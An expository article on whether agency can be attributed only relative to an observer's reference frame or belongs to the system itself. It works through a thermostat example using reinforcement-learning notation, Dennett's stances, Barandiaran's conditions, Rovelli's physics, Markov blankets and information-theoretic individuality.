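# Reference frames for attributing agency: formal models and the prospect of a universal standard

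## What a reference frame for agency is and what a universal standard would be

Agency is a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Biologists, philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers all use the idea, and few of them doubt that a person has it. It is harder to say which simpler things are agents, and what principle should decide. Examples include a rock rolling down a hill, a thermostat holding a room at a set temperature, and a robot crossing a floor.

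Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, credit the puzzle to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, used a lectern as the inert object. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, take a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer from one of his later essays. The thermostat appears in each set of examples, probably because it is the one on which people's intuitions differ.

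Abel and colleagues hold that the question of whether a system has agency can be answered only relative to a reference frame (a "frame" for short), the set of prior commitments an observer uses to make that judgment. Other writers hold that agency belongs to the system itself, regardless of who observes it. The dispute bears on whether there could be a universal standard, a way of judging agency that observers with different frames would all have to accept.

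### The thermostat in symbols

A very simple thermostat reads "cold" or "warm" and switches a heater on or off. It is a system, which here means anything one can describe as receiving inputs and producing outputs over time, whether or not it is an agent.

To describe it that way, someone has to draw a boundary between the system and its environment. If the boundary runs around the plastic box on the wall, the heater, the room and the weather are all outside it. The reading is then the system's input, and the switch command is its output.

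*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) supplies a notation for this. The notation comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how systems learn to choose actions that earn reward. The paper defines an interface as a pair of sets, the possible actions and the possible observations. For the thermostat, these are {on, off} and {cold, warm}. The definition requires at least two actions, so it covers a rock only if someone attributes to the rock a possible action other than rolling.

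A history is a sequence of action-observation pairs, such as: on, warm; off, warm; off, cold. The thermostat has four possible pairs, hence 64 possible histories of length three. Two functions then generate everything that happens:

- The environment gives the probability of each next observation, given the history so far and the latest action.
- The policy gives the probability of each action after each history. The thermostat's policy looks only at the last reading: "on" after "cold", "off" after "warm".

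The 2023 paper uses "agent" as another word for "policy". By that definition, the thermostat is an agent, and so is anything else with an interface, so the definition does not solve Dennett's puzzle.

A reward function specifies the goal by assigning a number to each pair of an action and the observation that follows it. Suppose the attributed goal is to keep the room warm without using the heater too much. Each "warm" reading adds 1 to the reward, and each step with the heater on subtracts 1/2. Suppose also that when the heater is on, the next reading is always "warm". When it is off, a cold room stays cold, and a warm room stays warm with probability 3/4.

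In the long run, the thermostat reads warm on four steps in five and runs the heater on one step in five, so it averages a reward of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per step. Leaving the heater on all the time averages 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and never turning it on eventually earns nothing. No policy beats 0.7 in this room, so the thermostat behaves optimally for that goal.

Orseau and colleagues use a utility function that scores the whole history up to the present, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can express goals that a score on a single pair cannot, such as avoiding two "cold" readings in a row. Either kind of function represents a goal that an observer attributes to the system, and the mathematics does not require the function to exist anywhere inside that system.

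One more quantity is needed, because two descriptions of the same thermostat can predict it unequally well. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a description gave to what actually happened, and lower is better. Suppose a description gave probability 1/2 to each of three observed actions:

Probability of the sequence: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

Log loss: −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits, or −ln(1/8) ≈ 2.08 nats

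Bits and nats differ only in the base of the logarithm. The description in this example predicts no better than a coin toss. One that gave probability 0.9 to each of the three actions would have a loss of about 0.46 bits, and one that gave each of them probability 1 would have no loss. If a description gives probability zero to something that then happens, its loss is infinite, so careful modellers rarely assign zeros.

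### Four conditions for agency

A policy and a reward function describe behaviour but do not specify what a system needs to count as an agent. For that, Abel and colleagues turn to Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), who set three conditions in *Defining Agency*. An agent must define its own individuality, be the active source of its activity (they call this interactional asymmetry), and regulate that activity according to its own norms.

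Their examples show how a system can meet some of the conditions and miss others. A gas in a container does not meet the individuality condition, because the container sets its limits. A kitten warming up against its mother is an individual, and the warmth serves a norm of the kitten's own body, but the mother drives the exchange. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease originates in that person but serves no norm. A bacterium that swims in ways that serve its own metabolism meets all three conditions.

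Abel and colleagues recast this as a four-part account:

1. Individuality: the system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.
2. Source of action: the system originates its actions, as a bird does when it flaps its wings and a wall does not when a wrecking ball knocks it over.
3. Normativity: the system has a goal or norm that regulates its dealings with the environment.
4. Adaptivity: the system adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.

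The four-part recasting is looser than the original 2009 definition in ways that matter for the thermostat. Barandiaran and colleagues do not make adaptivity a separate condition. Their full definition uses "adaptively" to mean that a change in how the system interacts with its environment helps maintain the processes that make up the system. A thermostat adapts in the four-part sense because its output follows its input, but not in the 2009 sense, because switching on a heater does not help maintain the thermostat. The individuality condition is also looser, since the four-part account requires only a boundary, while the 2009 paper requires that the system mark itself off from its surroundings.

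The three original conditions remain a common starting point. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) begins from them and reports McGregor's 2016 complaint that the definition is hard to put into mathematics. McGregor instead used Dennett's intentional stance to interpret systems from the outside, leaving their inner workings aside. The 2026 paper rejects this approach, arguing that it does not explain how a system initiates an action.

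### Dennett's three stances

For Dennett, a stance is a strategy for predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance works out what the thing is made of and what forces act on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook takes this stance when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone taking the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell from the outside of an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance fails when the thing breaks. Dennett gives the example of an alarm clock full of liquid helium, whose behavior has to be predicted from the physical stance.

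The intentional stance takes more steps. One decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what desires it ought to have. Finally, one predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs.

The thermostat can be described from all three stances. From the physical stance, a metal strip in the box bends as it cools and closes a contact. From the design stance, the box exists to close a circuit whenever the temperature drops below the set point. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives the intentional explanation that the thermostat closed its switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees and wanted it to be at 65. Describing machines this way was already a serious proposal in computer science when McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities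 to Machines* that ascribing beliefs and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively.

Dennett calls the thermostat about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention, with perhaps half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. Even those have little to do with heat, since the same mechanism with different attachments could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. He worries more about the lectern, which can be described as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believing that it is already there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett answers that it yields no prediction anyone lacked beforehand. He adds that adopting the intentional stance is a free choice, but how well it then works is an objective fact.

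Orseau and colleagues leave out the design stance and compare mechanical and goal-based descriptions by their simplicity. "Wanting to reach the ground" does not explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, so physics does better. A mechanical description of the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. For the thermostat, a rule for when to start heating and a goal of staying near the set temperature are about equally simple.

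### Two frames for one thermostat

For Abel and colleagues, a frame consists of four commitments, one for each condition: a boundary, a reference object, such as a set of causal variables, for deciding where actions originate, a principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones, and a choice of which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They don't define a frame mathematically, but the thermostat is simple enough that two frames for it can be written out. The frame on the right might suit a tenant whose landlord pays for the power.

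| Commitment | Wall-unit frame | Heating-system frame |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The box alone; the heater is outside | The box and the heater together |
| Causal variables | Reading, switch position, room temperature | The same |
| Goal | A warm room, with a cost of 1/2 for each step of heating | A warm room at any cost |
| Test of the goal | No other policy would earn more | The same |
| What counts as adaptation | Any change of output after a change of reading | The same |

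The thermostat behaves the same way in both frames, and we assume it meets the other conditions in each. In the wall-unit frame, it earns 0.7 per step, the most anything could earn, so the attribution (the verdict on its agency) is yes. In the heating-system frame, its warm readings earn 0.8 per step, but a heater that never switches off would earn 1, so the attribution is no.

A verdict is frame-dependent when it differs between at least two frames that are admissible, meaning that a given theory allows them as legitimate ways to describe the system. Under a theory that ruled out "at any cost" as a goal for thermostats, there would be no conflict here. The disagreement in this example comes from the goal, since the switching rule is the same in both frames. The change of boundary alters which object the verdict is about.

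Similar cases arise outside reinforcement learning. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, 2023) requires an agent to have parts, because only a system with internal structure can model its surroundings. An atom can therefore qualify as an agent only if a physicist treats it as a composite of particles rather than as a single unit.

### Three meanings of "universal standard"

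People who ask for a universal standard of agency may want any of three things, and relative velocity in physics helps distinguish them. When a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second through a train moving at 30 metres per second, someone on the platform correctly measures the passenger's velocity as 31 metres per second, and someone sitting in the carriage correctly measures it as 1.

A universal standard could be an invariant, meaning a quantity or verdict that is the same in every admissible frame. The walker's velocity depends on the frame, but at everyday speeds the difference between the walker's velocity and the seated passenger's does not (31 − 30 from the platform, 1 − 0 from the carriage). An invariant verdict on agency would be a yes or no that stays the same under every admissible change of boundary, variables, goal or adaptation class. How demanding this is depends on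 how many frames the theory admits, since every verdict is trivially invariant if there is only one.

A conversion rule is a weaker requirement. The observer on the platform subtracts 30 to get the passenger's figure, and the passenger adds 30 to get the observer's. They still report different numbers, but each can work out what the other will find and why. A conversion rule for agency would let an observer using the wall-unit frame work out the verdict in the heating-system frame. The observer would need more than the word "yes" to do this. They would also need the thermostat's policy and the room's behaviour, from which both the 0.8 and the 1 follow.

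A selection rule picks one frame out of the admissible ones. Railways measure a train's speed relative to the track, and everyone who applies the same convention to the walker will report 31. The convention settles which figure to report, but the passenger's figure of 1 is still correct. For agency, Abel and colleagues mention one candidate rule, drawn from Dennett, which is to choose the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. They do not endorse it, and they leave open which selection rules are defensible. An observer who was content with a different frame would still need a reason to accept the rule.

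## The view that agency exists only relative to a chosen frame

Two people can disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent because they attribute different goals to it. Abel and colleagues think every judgment about agency depends on a frame in this way, and that the frame's commitments are arbitrary.

The argument comes out of reinforcement learning. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the field has no standard model of an agent, though it has one of an environment, the Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. They listed the boundary between agent and environment among the open questions. The 2025 paper argues in turn that each of the four conditions for agency is relative to a frame, and concludes that agency is too.

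### The four properties

Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may be part of what the person acts and observes with. A person feeling their way across a dark room perceives the floor through the stick, so the boundary plausibly runs around its far end. If they are instead deciding whether to buy the stick, they perceive the stick itself, and the boundary runs at the skin. One can likewise draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and Jiang showed in 2019 that quantities such as the optimal policy can change with the boundary.

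Abel and colleagues anticipate an obvious objection to this part of the argument, that someone who moves the boundary may just be talking about a different system. If two people give different answers about whether "it" weighs more than a kilogram because only one of them is including the stick, they don't disagree about weight. Abel and colleagues answer that their case does not rest only on the boundary, since the other three properties are relative as well.

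The source of an action is harder to determine. A wall knocked over by a wrecking ball seems to fail this condition because the energy came from the ball and its operator. To test this, an observer needs a model of what causes what, and Kenton and colleagues found that the choice of variables in such a model can determine whether it contains an agent. Abel and colleagues do not give a set of variables under which the wall would pass.

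Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. An observer can still credit it with the goal of setting the room to 20°, which it always achieves. A rock can likewise be credited with the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Goals assigned this freely explain nothing, so an observer needs some principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones. Behaviour alone does not supply that principle, because a reward that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Abel and colleagues mention several candidates, including Occam's razor, the principle of maximum entropy (which favours the least committal explanation that fits the data), and Dennett's test of whether talk of goals is useful. They count these principles as part of the frame because all of them come from outside the system.

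The engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the question that matters is what it is adaptive to. Whether a thermostat is adaptive, for example, depends on what an observer counts as adaptation. If any change of output counts, the thermostat is adaptive, because it does one thing after a "cold" reading and another after a "warm" one. If only a change in its rule counts, it is not adaptive, because it always does the same thing after the same reading.

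### A theorem about adaptation

In their 2023 paper on continual learning, Abel and colleagues proved a theorem that supports the claim about adaptivity. They call any non-empty set of policies an agent basis, which serves as the reference class. A learning rule picks one policy from the basis after each history. The basis generates a policy if some learning rule, by switching among the basis's members, reproduces what that policy does after every history that can occur. Theorem 3.1 states that for any policy in any environment, infinitely many bases generate the policy without containing it. One can therefore describe any policy as if it were a search through other policies.

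One possible basis for the thermostat has two members, "always on" and "always off". A learning rule that picks "always on" after a cold reading and "always off" after a warm one behaves exactly like the thermostat. As long as both readings keep coming up, the rule never stops switching, so the thermostat is a continual learning agent relative to this basis under the 2023 definition. If the thermostat's own rule is added to the basis, the learning rule can pick it at the start and never switch, so the thermostat is not a continual learner relative to the larger basis. This second result follows from a simple result in the 2023 paper, that any policy in a basis counts as having already settled there, rather than from Theorem 3.1, the only theorem that the 2025 paper cites for its claim.

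The proof of Theorem 3.1 is short:

1. Number all the histories that can occur.
2. Build one policy that copies the original after even-numbered histories and does something different after odd-numbered ones.
3. Build another policy that does the reverse.
4. After each history, pick whichever of the two is copying the original.

Neither policy is the original, but switching between them reproduces it exactly. The same is true of three policies that take turns, each copying the original after every third history, and of any larger number.

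Because this construction works on any policy, it also works on a thermostat stuck at "on". Suppose the reading is always warm when the heater is on, so only one history of each length can occur. One policy turns the heater on after histories of even length and off after histories of odd length, and the other does the opposite. A learning rule that alternates between them keeps the heater on forever. By the 2023 definition, the stuck thermostat is a continual learning agent relative to these two policies, even though its output never changes. The theorem is correct, but the search it describes can be just a way of describing fixed behavior.

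Abel and colleagues also proved in the 2023 paper that no algorithm can decide, for every policy, environment and basis, whether the policy ever settles on a member of the basis. The answer is easy to work out for a thermostat. But in general, an observer could have a complete description of a system and of someone else's reference class and still have no conversion rule guaranteed to produce the other person's verdict.

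### From the properties to agency

Once someone has fixed a boundary, Abel and colleagues treat agency as the conjunction of the other three properties. For a system x and a frame f:

agency(x, f) = source(x, f) AND goal(x, f) AND adaptive(x, f)

Since each part needs a frame, they conclude that agency is frame-dependent. The formula shows that a verdict requires a frame, but not that different frames give different verdicts. An input may make no difference to the result, as in the product 0 × f, which equals 0 for every f.

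If agency requires several properties together, the verdict on whether a system is an agent can be the same in every frame even when those properties vary between frames. A wall that is not the source of its fall on any reasonable list of variables is not an agent in any frame, whatever goals people invent for it. Suppose instead that a system counts as the source of its actions in some frames and has a meaningful goal in others, but never both in the same frame. Both properties are then relative to the frame, but the system is not an agent in any of them.

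The inference would hold if observers could choose each commitment independently and the system passed each of the three tests under at least one admissible choice. An observer who made the favourable choice every time would then count the system as an agent, and an observer who made even one unfavourable choice, where one exists, would not. But the commitments are not obviously independent. Adaptation has to serve the goal, so what counts as adaptation depends partly on the goal. The stuck thermostat is "adaptive" relative to its pair of alternating policies, but the alternation serves no goal.

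The four claims also differ in how many systems they cover.

| Property | What is said to be relative | Coverage of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Where the system ends | Nearly all agents |
| Source of action | Whether a causal model contains an agent | There exist cases |
| Goal | Whether the pursuit of a goal is meaningful | Nearly all input-output systems |
| Adaptivity | Whether the system adapts | Many input-output systems |

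None of these claims covers every system, but the conclusion is about any measurement of agency. The cases that support the claim about source may not be among the many systems that support the claim about adaptivity.

With the two extra premises, however, the argument doesn't need all four claims. If a system passes the tests for source and adaptivity in some frame, changing what counts as a meaningful goal is enough to reverse the verdict on whether it is an agent. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about goals, which also covers nearly all systems.

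Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They offer neither a formal proof nor a definition of a frame, though they suspect that the field already has the building blocks for both. They also expect the conclusion to hold however the debate over the meaning of "agency" turns out, but the only alternative definition they discuss is one that merges goals and adaptivity into a single condition. Without a definition of a frame, the argument does not settle whether the verdict on the stuck thermostat can vary, because that depends on whether an admissible frame may use a reference class as contrived as the alternating pair.

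### Whether the choice is arbitrary

An observer may have to make a choice without that choice being arbitrary. A nurse has to choose where to put a blood-pressure cuff, and the reading changes with the height of the arm, but there are good reasons for measuring at heart level. If the choices behind agency were arbitrary, it would be easy to see why Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that agency could no longer be an objective feature of a system.

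Abel and three of his 2025 coauthors had defended a less sweeping position in 2023, in a paper with two other colleagues. They considered whether the dependence on a basis made their definition of continual learning empty. They conjectured that any such definition would rest on an arbitrarily chosen reference object, but argued that in practice the choice of basis is not arbitrary. If someone builds a learner around a neural network, each setting of the network's weights is a policy, and together these policies form an obvious basis. Memory and computing power limit the network's size, and the learning rule has to be efficient enough to run. There is no comparable reason to choose the alternating pair as the basis for a stuck thermostat.

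*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that have some representation of their state and takes as the basis a set of policies over that representation. If a plain thermostat's state is its last reading, its switching rule is already one of these policies, and it never leaves that policy, so it does not learn. A thermostat that kept revising its rule as the household's habits changed would learn. This fits ordinary intuitions fairly well, but it requires knowing what state the system keeps, which is easier for the person who built it than for an outside observer.

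*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) accepts that agency is relative but denies that this is an arbitrary effect of the observer. Its definition of an agent depends on what counts as outside the system, which large-scale labels count as objects, how far ahead one looks, and a policy for maintaining the object. On this account, these choices help specify the level of description, and comparisons between systems are valid only when the choices match. Two observers who accepted this would know when their verdicts were comparable, but they would still have to agree on which choices to match.

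### Measuring influence in both directions

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same authors to the earlier 2025 paper, comes closer to a measurement. It measures two kinds of influence in bits. Plasticity is how much a system's observations influence its later actions, and empowerment is how much its actions influence its later observations. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both are above zero. This proposal leaves out goals, the property on which the argument for frame-dependence mostly rests.

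Both quantities use directed information, written I(O → A) for the influence of observations on actions. At each step, one asks how much the observations so far reduce the uncertainty about the next action, given the earlier actions, and then adds up the answers. The definitions are:

Plasticity of a policy = the largest I(O → A) over a chosen set of environments

Empowerment in an environment = the largest I(A → O) over a chosen set of policies

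Take the same thermostat and room as before, where a warm room turns cold with probability 1/4 when the heater is off. Someone who knows only the past actions can be unsure of the next one only if the heater was just off, which happens on four steps in five. The reading removes all of that uncertainty. An event with probability 1/4 has an uncertainty of about 0.811 bits, so:

Plasticity per step: 0.8 × 0.811 ≈ 0.65 bits

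The thermostat's empowerment depends on which policies one includes. If the set contains only its own policy, the earlier readings determine each action, so the action adds no information about the next reading beyond what they provide. Empowerment is then zero, and the thermostat is not an agent. If the set contains every possible policy, the thermostat can count as an agent. In a cold room, whether the heater is on or off determines the next reading, so a choice made by tossing a coin carries 1 bit of information about that reading. Abel and colleagues allow both uses of the measure, the first for actual influence and the second for potential influence, but their proposed criterion does not specify which applies.

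Whether the thermostat counts as an agent therefore depends on the frame under the new criterion as well. But Abel and colleagues also proved that a policy has zero plasticity relative to every set of environments and every time window if its output is constant or depends only on how much time has passed. Under this criterion, observers who agree on the interface must all conclude that such a system is not an agent. The broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° is one of these systems, even though its goal may be relative to a frame.

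Under this criterion, any system that qualifies as an agent in a particular environment, judged by its own policy, makes that environment an agent too. This follows because the mathematics treats agent and environment as interchangeable, and Abel and colleagues proved that each one's plasticity equals the other's empowerment. The result is natural in their example of two people playing poker, where each player is the other's environment. It is much less natural for a robot and the floor it crosses, and a criterion that distinguished the robot from the floor would probably have to bring goals back in. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) builds on these definitions and keeps their dependence on time windows and on the chosen set of environments or policies.

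### Rovelli's argument from physics

The physicist Carlo Rovelli had already reached a similar view while working on a different problem. Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, asked how an agent can be free to choose when it is itself a physical system that obeys the laws of nature. He answered that agency belongs to a way of describing events. A physicist might say that if an agent compresses a gas, the gas's temperature rises. The agent could be a person pushing a piston or the wind driving a mass of air down a mountainside, and the effect on the gas is the same. Each is an agent in an account that starts with the compression and ignores what led up to it.

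For Rovelli, the agent is the system whose physical links an account neglects. Rewording the law as "whenever something compresses the gas, it warms up" removes the agent. Similarly, the thermostat is an agent in an account of a room's air that takes the heater's switching as given. If the account includes how the thermostat works, it no longer omits anything that the word "agent" could refer to.

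People usually mean something narrower by the word, and Rovelli distinguishes several notions:

- An external agent is any system whose reasons for acting we disregard, such as a meteorite hitting the Moon.
- An internal agent has complex workings that we could reconstruct, such as a computer that controls a door.
- A random agent behaves in a genuinely probabilistic way.
- An independent agent has workings too complex for us to reconstruct, such as a person deciding whether to open the door.

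He adds a supernatural agent, which would obey no physical laws, and sets it aside. The thermostat is best classed as an internal agent. The line between internal and independent agents depends on what "we" can reconstruct, so an observer with much better neuroscience might classify a person differently.

Rovelli also works out what making a choice costs physically. In his model, a hot system plays the agent and a colder one plays the world. The world has N parts, which quickly even out their energies. Now and then the two systems interact, and some heat flows into one of the parts, which stands out for a while. Nobody could have predicted from the large-scale description which part it would be, so the interaction selects one of N alternatives and produces log₂ N bits of information. With eight parts, that is 3 bits. Rovelli argues that a rise in entropy has to pay for this information:

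log₂ N < ΔS ≈ Q/T_w − Q/T_a

Here Q is the heat that flows in one interaction, and T_w and T_a are the temperatures of the world and the agent. If the temperatures are equal, the right-hand side is zero and no choice is possible.

A hot lump of metal could satisfy this model without having a goal or adapting to anything, so it would fail the four conditions that Abel and colleagues use. The two views agree that agency depends on the description, but they are about rather different things. Rovelli also restricts descriptions in a way the 2025 paper does not. His large-scale variables must be accessible to us and approximately predictable without using any others. Many sets of variables would fail that test. For Rovelli, an independent agent appears where a description that normally passes the test stops working for a while, because the large-scale past no longer fixes the large-scale future.

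In quantum theory, two observers can disagree about whether something is an agent and still translate between their descriptions. *Agency under indefinite causality* (2025) deals with processes in which two operations, one by Alice and one by Bob, have no fixed order. Bob is a well-defined agent from his own perspective and can send signals to others, but from Alice's perspective his single operation appears in a superposition of two times, before and after hers, and he need not count as an agent. Transforming to Bob's frame turns the two appearances back into one operation. *Causality from the spectrum* (2026) defines an agent minimally, as a grouping of an input and an output, so a different grouping gives different agents. Neither definition involves goals, which makes the translation much easier than it would be for the thermostat.

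## The view that agency belongs to the system itself

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent must define its own individuality, rather than depend on an observer to separate it from its surroundings. An observer who draws a boundary around a thermostat is also an agent, so something must separate that observer from the rest of the world. If this always took another observer, the second would need a third, and so on without end. They conclude that some systems must distinguish themselves from their surroundings without an observer's help.

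The regress is a weaker objection to frame-dependence than it seems, because an observer has to exist in order to draw a boundary but doesn't first have to be classified as an agent. The argument works better as a challenge. If some systems mark their own boundaries, an observer who draws them elsewhere has missed a fact about those systems. Supporting this challenge requires an account of how a system could mark its own boundary.

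### A boundary that the system makes

People often group objects for their own convenience. A table, a pen, a computer and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone works there. A clock's parts are physically linked, but Barandiaran and colleagues think that what belongs to it as a clock still depends on someone's use for it. They say much the same about robots, which people tend to call agents because their parts move as one body and they perform well by the designer's criteria.

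A bacterium is different. Its metabolism produces its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that metabolism needs. Barandiaran and colleagues generalise from this to a procedure that does not mention life:

1. Take a set of processes and look for a network in which each process depends on at least one of the others and enables at least one of the others. Any process in the network would run down if it were cut off from the rest.
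2. That network is the system. Processes that the network depends on, but that do not depend on it in turn, stay outside.
3. The conditions under which the network keeps going supply its norms.
4. The system is an agent if it also alters its exchanges with the environment in ways that help to maintain some of its own processes.

Sugar drifting past a bacterium feeds the network, but it would drift without the bacterium too, so the drifting belongs to the environment. The bacterium's own metabolism sets both this boundary and the norm by which the bacterium can fail. A bacterium that swims away from its food fails by that norm, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still defends this position and bases agency on self-sustaining systems far from equilibrium.

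A thermostat does not pass, although its parts form a closed loop. The bending of its metal strip controls the switch, the switch controls the heater, the heater warms the room, and the room's warmth bends the strip. But the strip does not run down in isolation, since it would still bend with the temperature if someone carried it into the garden. The norm also comes from outside, from whoever set the dial to 20°, and the thermostat is not harmed if it lets the room freeze.

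The thermostat has feedback. Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*, distinguish regulation from feedback and homeostasis, and one of their two main examples is chemotaxis, the way bacteria swim towards some chemicals and away from others. One of their coauthors, the philosopher Alvaro Moreno, later distinguished the simplest known agent from the simplest possible one, whether it arose naturally or in a laboratory, in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency* (2018). Finding the simplest possible agent means working out which materials and organisation agency requires. Moreno argues that researchers cannot do this by synthesis alone and must also study how biology produced agents.

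If this is right, whether a robot could be an agent depends on how it is organised, not on how an observer describes it. Those who agree on this still disagree about the conditions for agency. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, requires a self-producing organisation and a goal that the system embodies, and finds both only in organisms so far. Barandiaran and colleagues allow the processes to be patterns of brain activity or even social habits, so they do not restrict agency to living things. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial reinforcement learners already meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. Barandiaran and colleagues would presumably object that a reward function written by a programmer reflects the programmer's norm rather than the system's own.

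### What the observer still has to choose

Under this account an observer no longer chooses the boundary directly, but someone still has to supply the set of processes in step 1 and say what "depends on" means. Barandiaran and colleagues chose the term for its generality. It can mean that one process keeps another stable, supplies it with material or energy, or limits what it can do. What falls inside the network could also depend on the timescale. For example, a person can digest lunch without their gut bacteria but may not stay healthy for years without them.

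The definition also allows self-maintaining systems to overlap, since a cell is one and so is the animal that contains it. Barzegar and colleagues count both an ant and its anthill as agents in the appropriate context, and they take such cases to show that agency depends on perspective. The cases do not seem to show this, because someone who studies the ant and someone who studies the anthill have chosen different subjects, and each can accept everything the other says. The timescale is a harder problem for the view that the system fixes the frame, because changing it can change where we judge a single system to end.

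Barandiaran and colleagues also try to get the source of action from the system. Energy will not do as a criterion, they argue, because a gliding bird uses the wind's energy and is still acting. Statistical influence will not do either, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it look almost identical once they are in the air. What distinguishes the diver is a brief change that the diver made to the conditions of the interaction. In slightly simplified notation, with S for the state of the system and E for the state of the environment:

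dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

The first two equations treat system and environment alike. The third breaks the symmetry, because at certain times the system changes p, one of the conditions under which the first two equations hold. For the diver, p includes standing on solid ground.

The thermostat satisfies the third equation, with p as the connection between the heater and its power supply. A modeler could instead write the switch position as an ordinary variable within S, which would remove the asymmetry from the equations. Barandiaran and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that some constraints, such as the edge of the cliff, cannot be rewritten as variables. But since the thermostat's switch can be, the asymmetry in simple devices depends on how the modeler writes the model.

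### Reading the boundary off the statistics

If a system really marks itself off, the boundary ought to show up in data. The best-known way of looking for it relies on conditional independence. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Among children of exactly the same age, it predicts little or nothing. Two quantities A and B are conditionally independent given C when

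P(A, B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

Two variables A and B are conditionally independent given C if, once someone knows C, learning A doesn't help them predict B. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes everything on one side of it conditionally independent of everything on the other. Judea Pearl introduced the term as an aid to computation, since anyone who knows a variable's blanket can ignore everything else when predicting that variable. Supporters of the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of brains and living things, use blankets to define the boundary between an agent and its environment. The blanket then consists of what the agent senses and what it does.

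The thermostat has a blanket of this kind. An observer with the full record of its readings and switch commands can learn nothing more about the weather from what happened inside the thermostat, or about what happened inside it from the weather.

However, the same is true of the box and the heater together, whose blanket is the record of readings and heat output. The wall-unit frame and the heating-system frame therefore both pass. The metal strip alone also has a blanket. In any chain of causes A → B → C → D → E, each middle link separates what comes before it from what comes after it. Conditional independence therefore identifies many possible boundaries, and choosing one requires another criterion.

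Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that two uses of the term "Markov blanket" have been confused. "Pearl blankets" are features of a model that help a modeller draw inferences, while "Friston blankets" are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. Pearl blankets have empirical support but can justify only limited philosophical conclusions. Friston blankets could justify stronger ones, but they need strong theoretical assumptions. Baltieri (2021), a coauthor, adds in his summary of the paper that conclusions about what exists require metaphysical premises beyond the mathematics.

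In a reply titled *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept the distinction but argue that it is not sharp, because there is a continuum between treating a blanket as a tool and treating it as a real boundary. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, challenge the critics' view from a realist position. Another commentary, *There is no “inference within a model”*, is more pessimistic than the original critique and argues that neither kind of blanket is suited to deciding whether the mind extends beyond the organism.

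The realists may well be right that blankets can be real, but that would not settle where the thermostat's boundary lies, because the blanket around the box and the blanket around the box and heater are real in the same sense. To choose between them, a realist needs a further condition, and self-maintenance is an obvious candidate. But the self-maintaining organisation would then determine the boundary, which the blanket would only describe.

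### Individuals as carriers of information

David Krakauer and colleagues proposed a measure that could at least rank boundaries in *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2020). On their account, an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its own past into its future. The measure uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If S is the state of a candidate individual and E is the state of its environment, then

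I(Sₙ, Eₙ; Sₙ₊₁) = I(Sₙ; Sₙ₊₁) + I(Eₙ; Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ)

The left side is all the information the present gives about the candidate's next state. The first term on the right is the part its own state provides, and the second is what the environment adds. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish three forms of individuality. A high first term indicates an organismal individual. A colonial individual has a high I(Sₙ; Sₙ₊₁ | Eₙ), meaning that its own state still helps to predict its future once the environment is taken into account. In the third form, the environment provides most of the information about the next state.

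These quantities are easy to calculate for the thermostat and room used earlier, where the heater runs on one step in five. Let S be the switch position and E the latest reading:

Total: 0.72 bits

From the switch's own past: 0.07 bits

Added by the room: 0.65 bits

If one already knows the reading, the switch's past adds nothing, so the colonial measure is zero. This seems right for a device that only reacts. A bacterium, which keeps its genome and much of its chemistry from one moment to the next, would score far higher.

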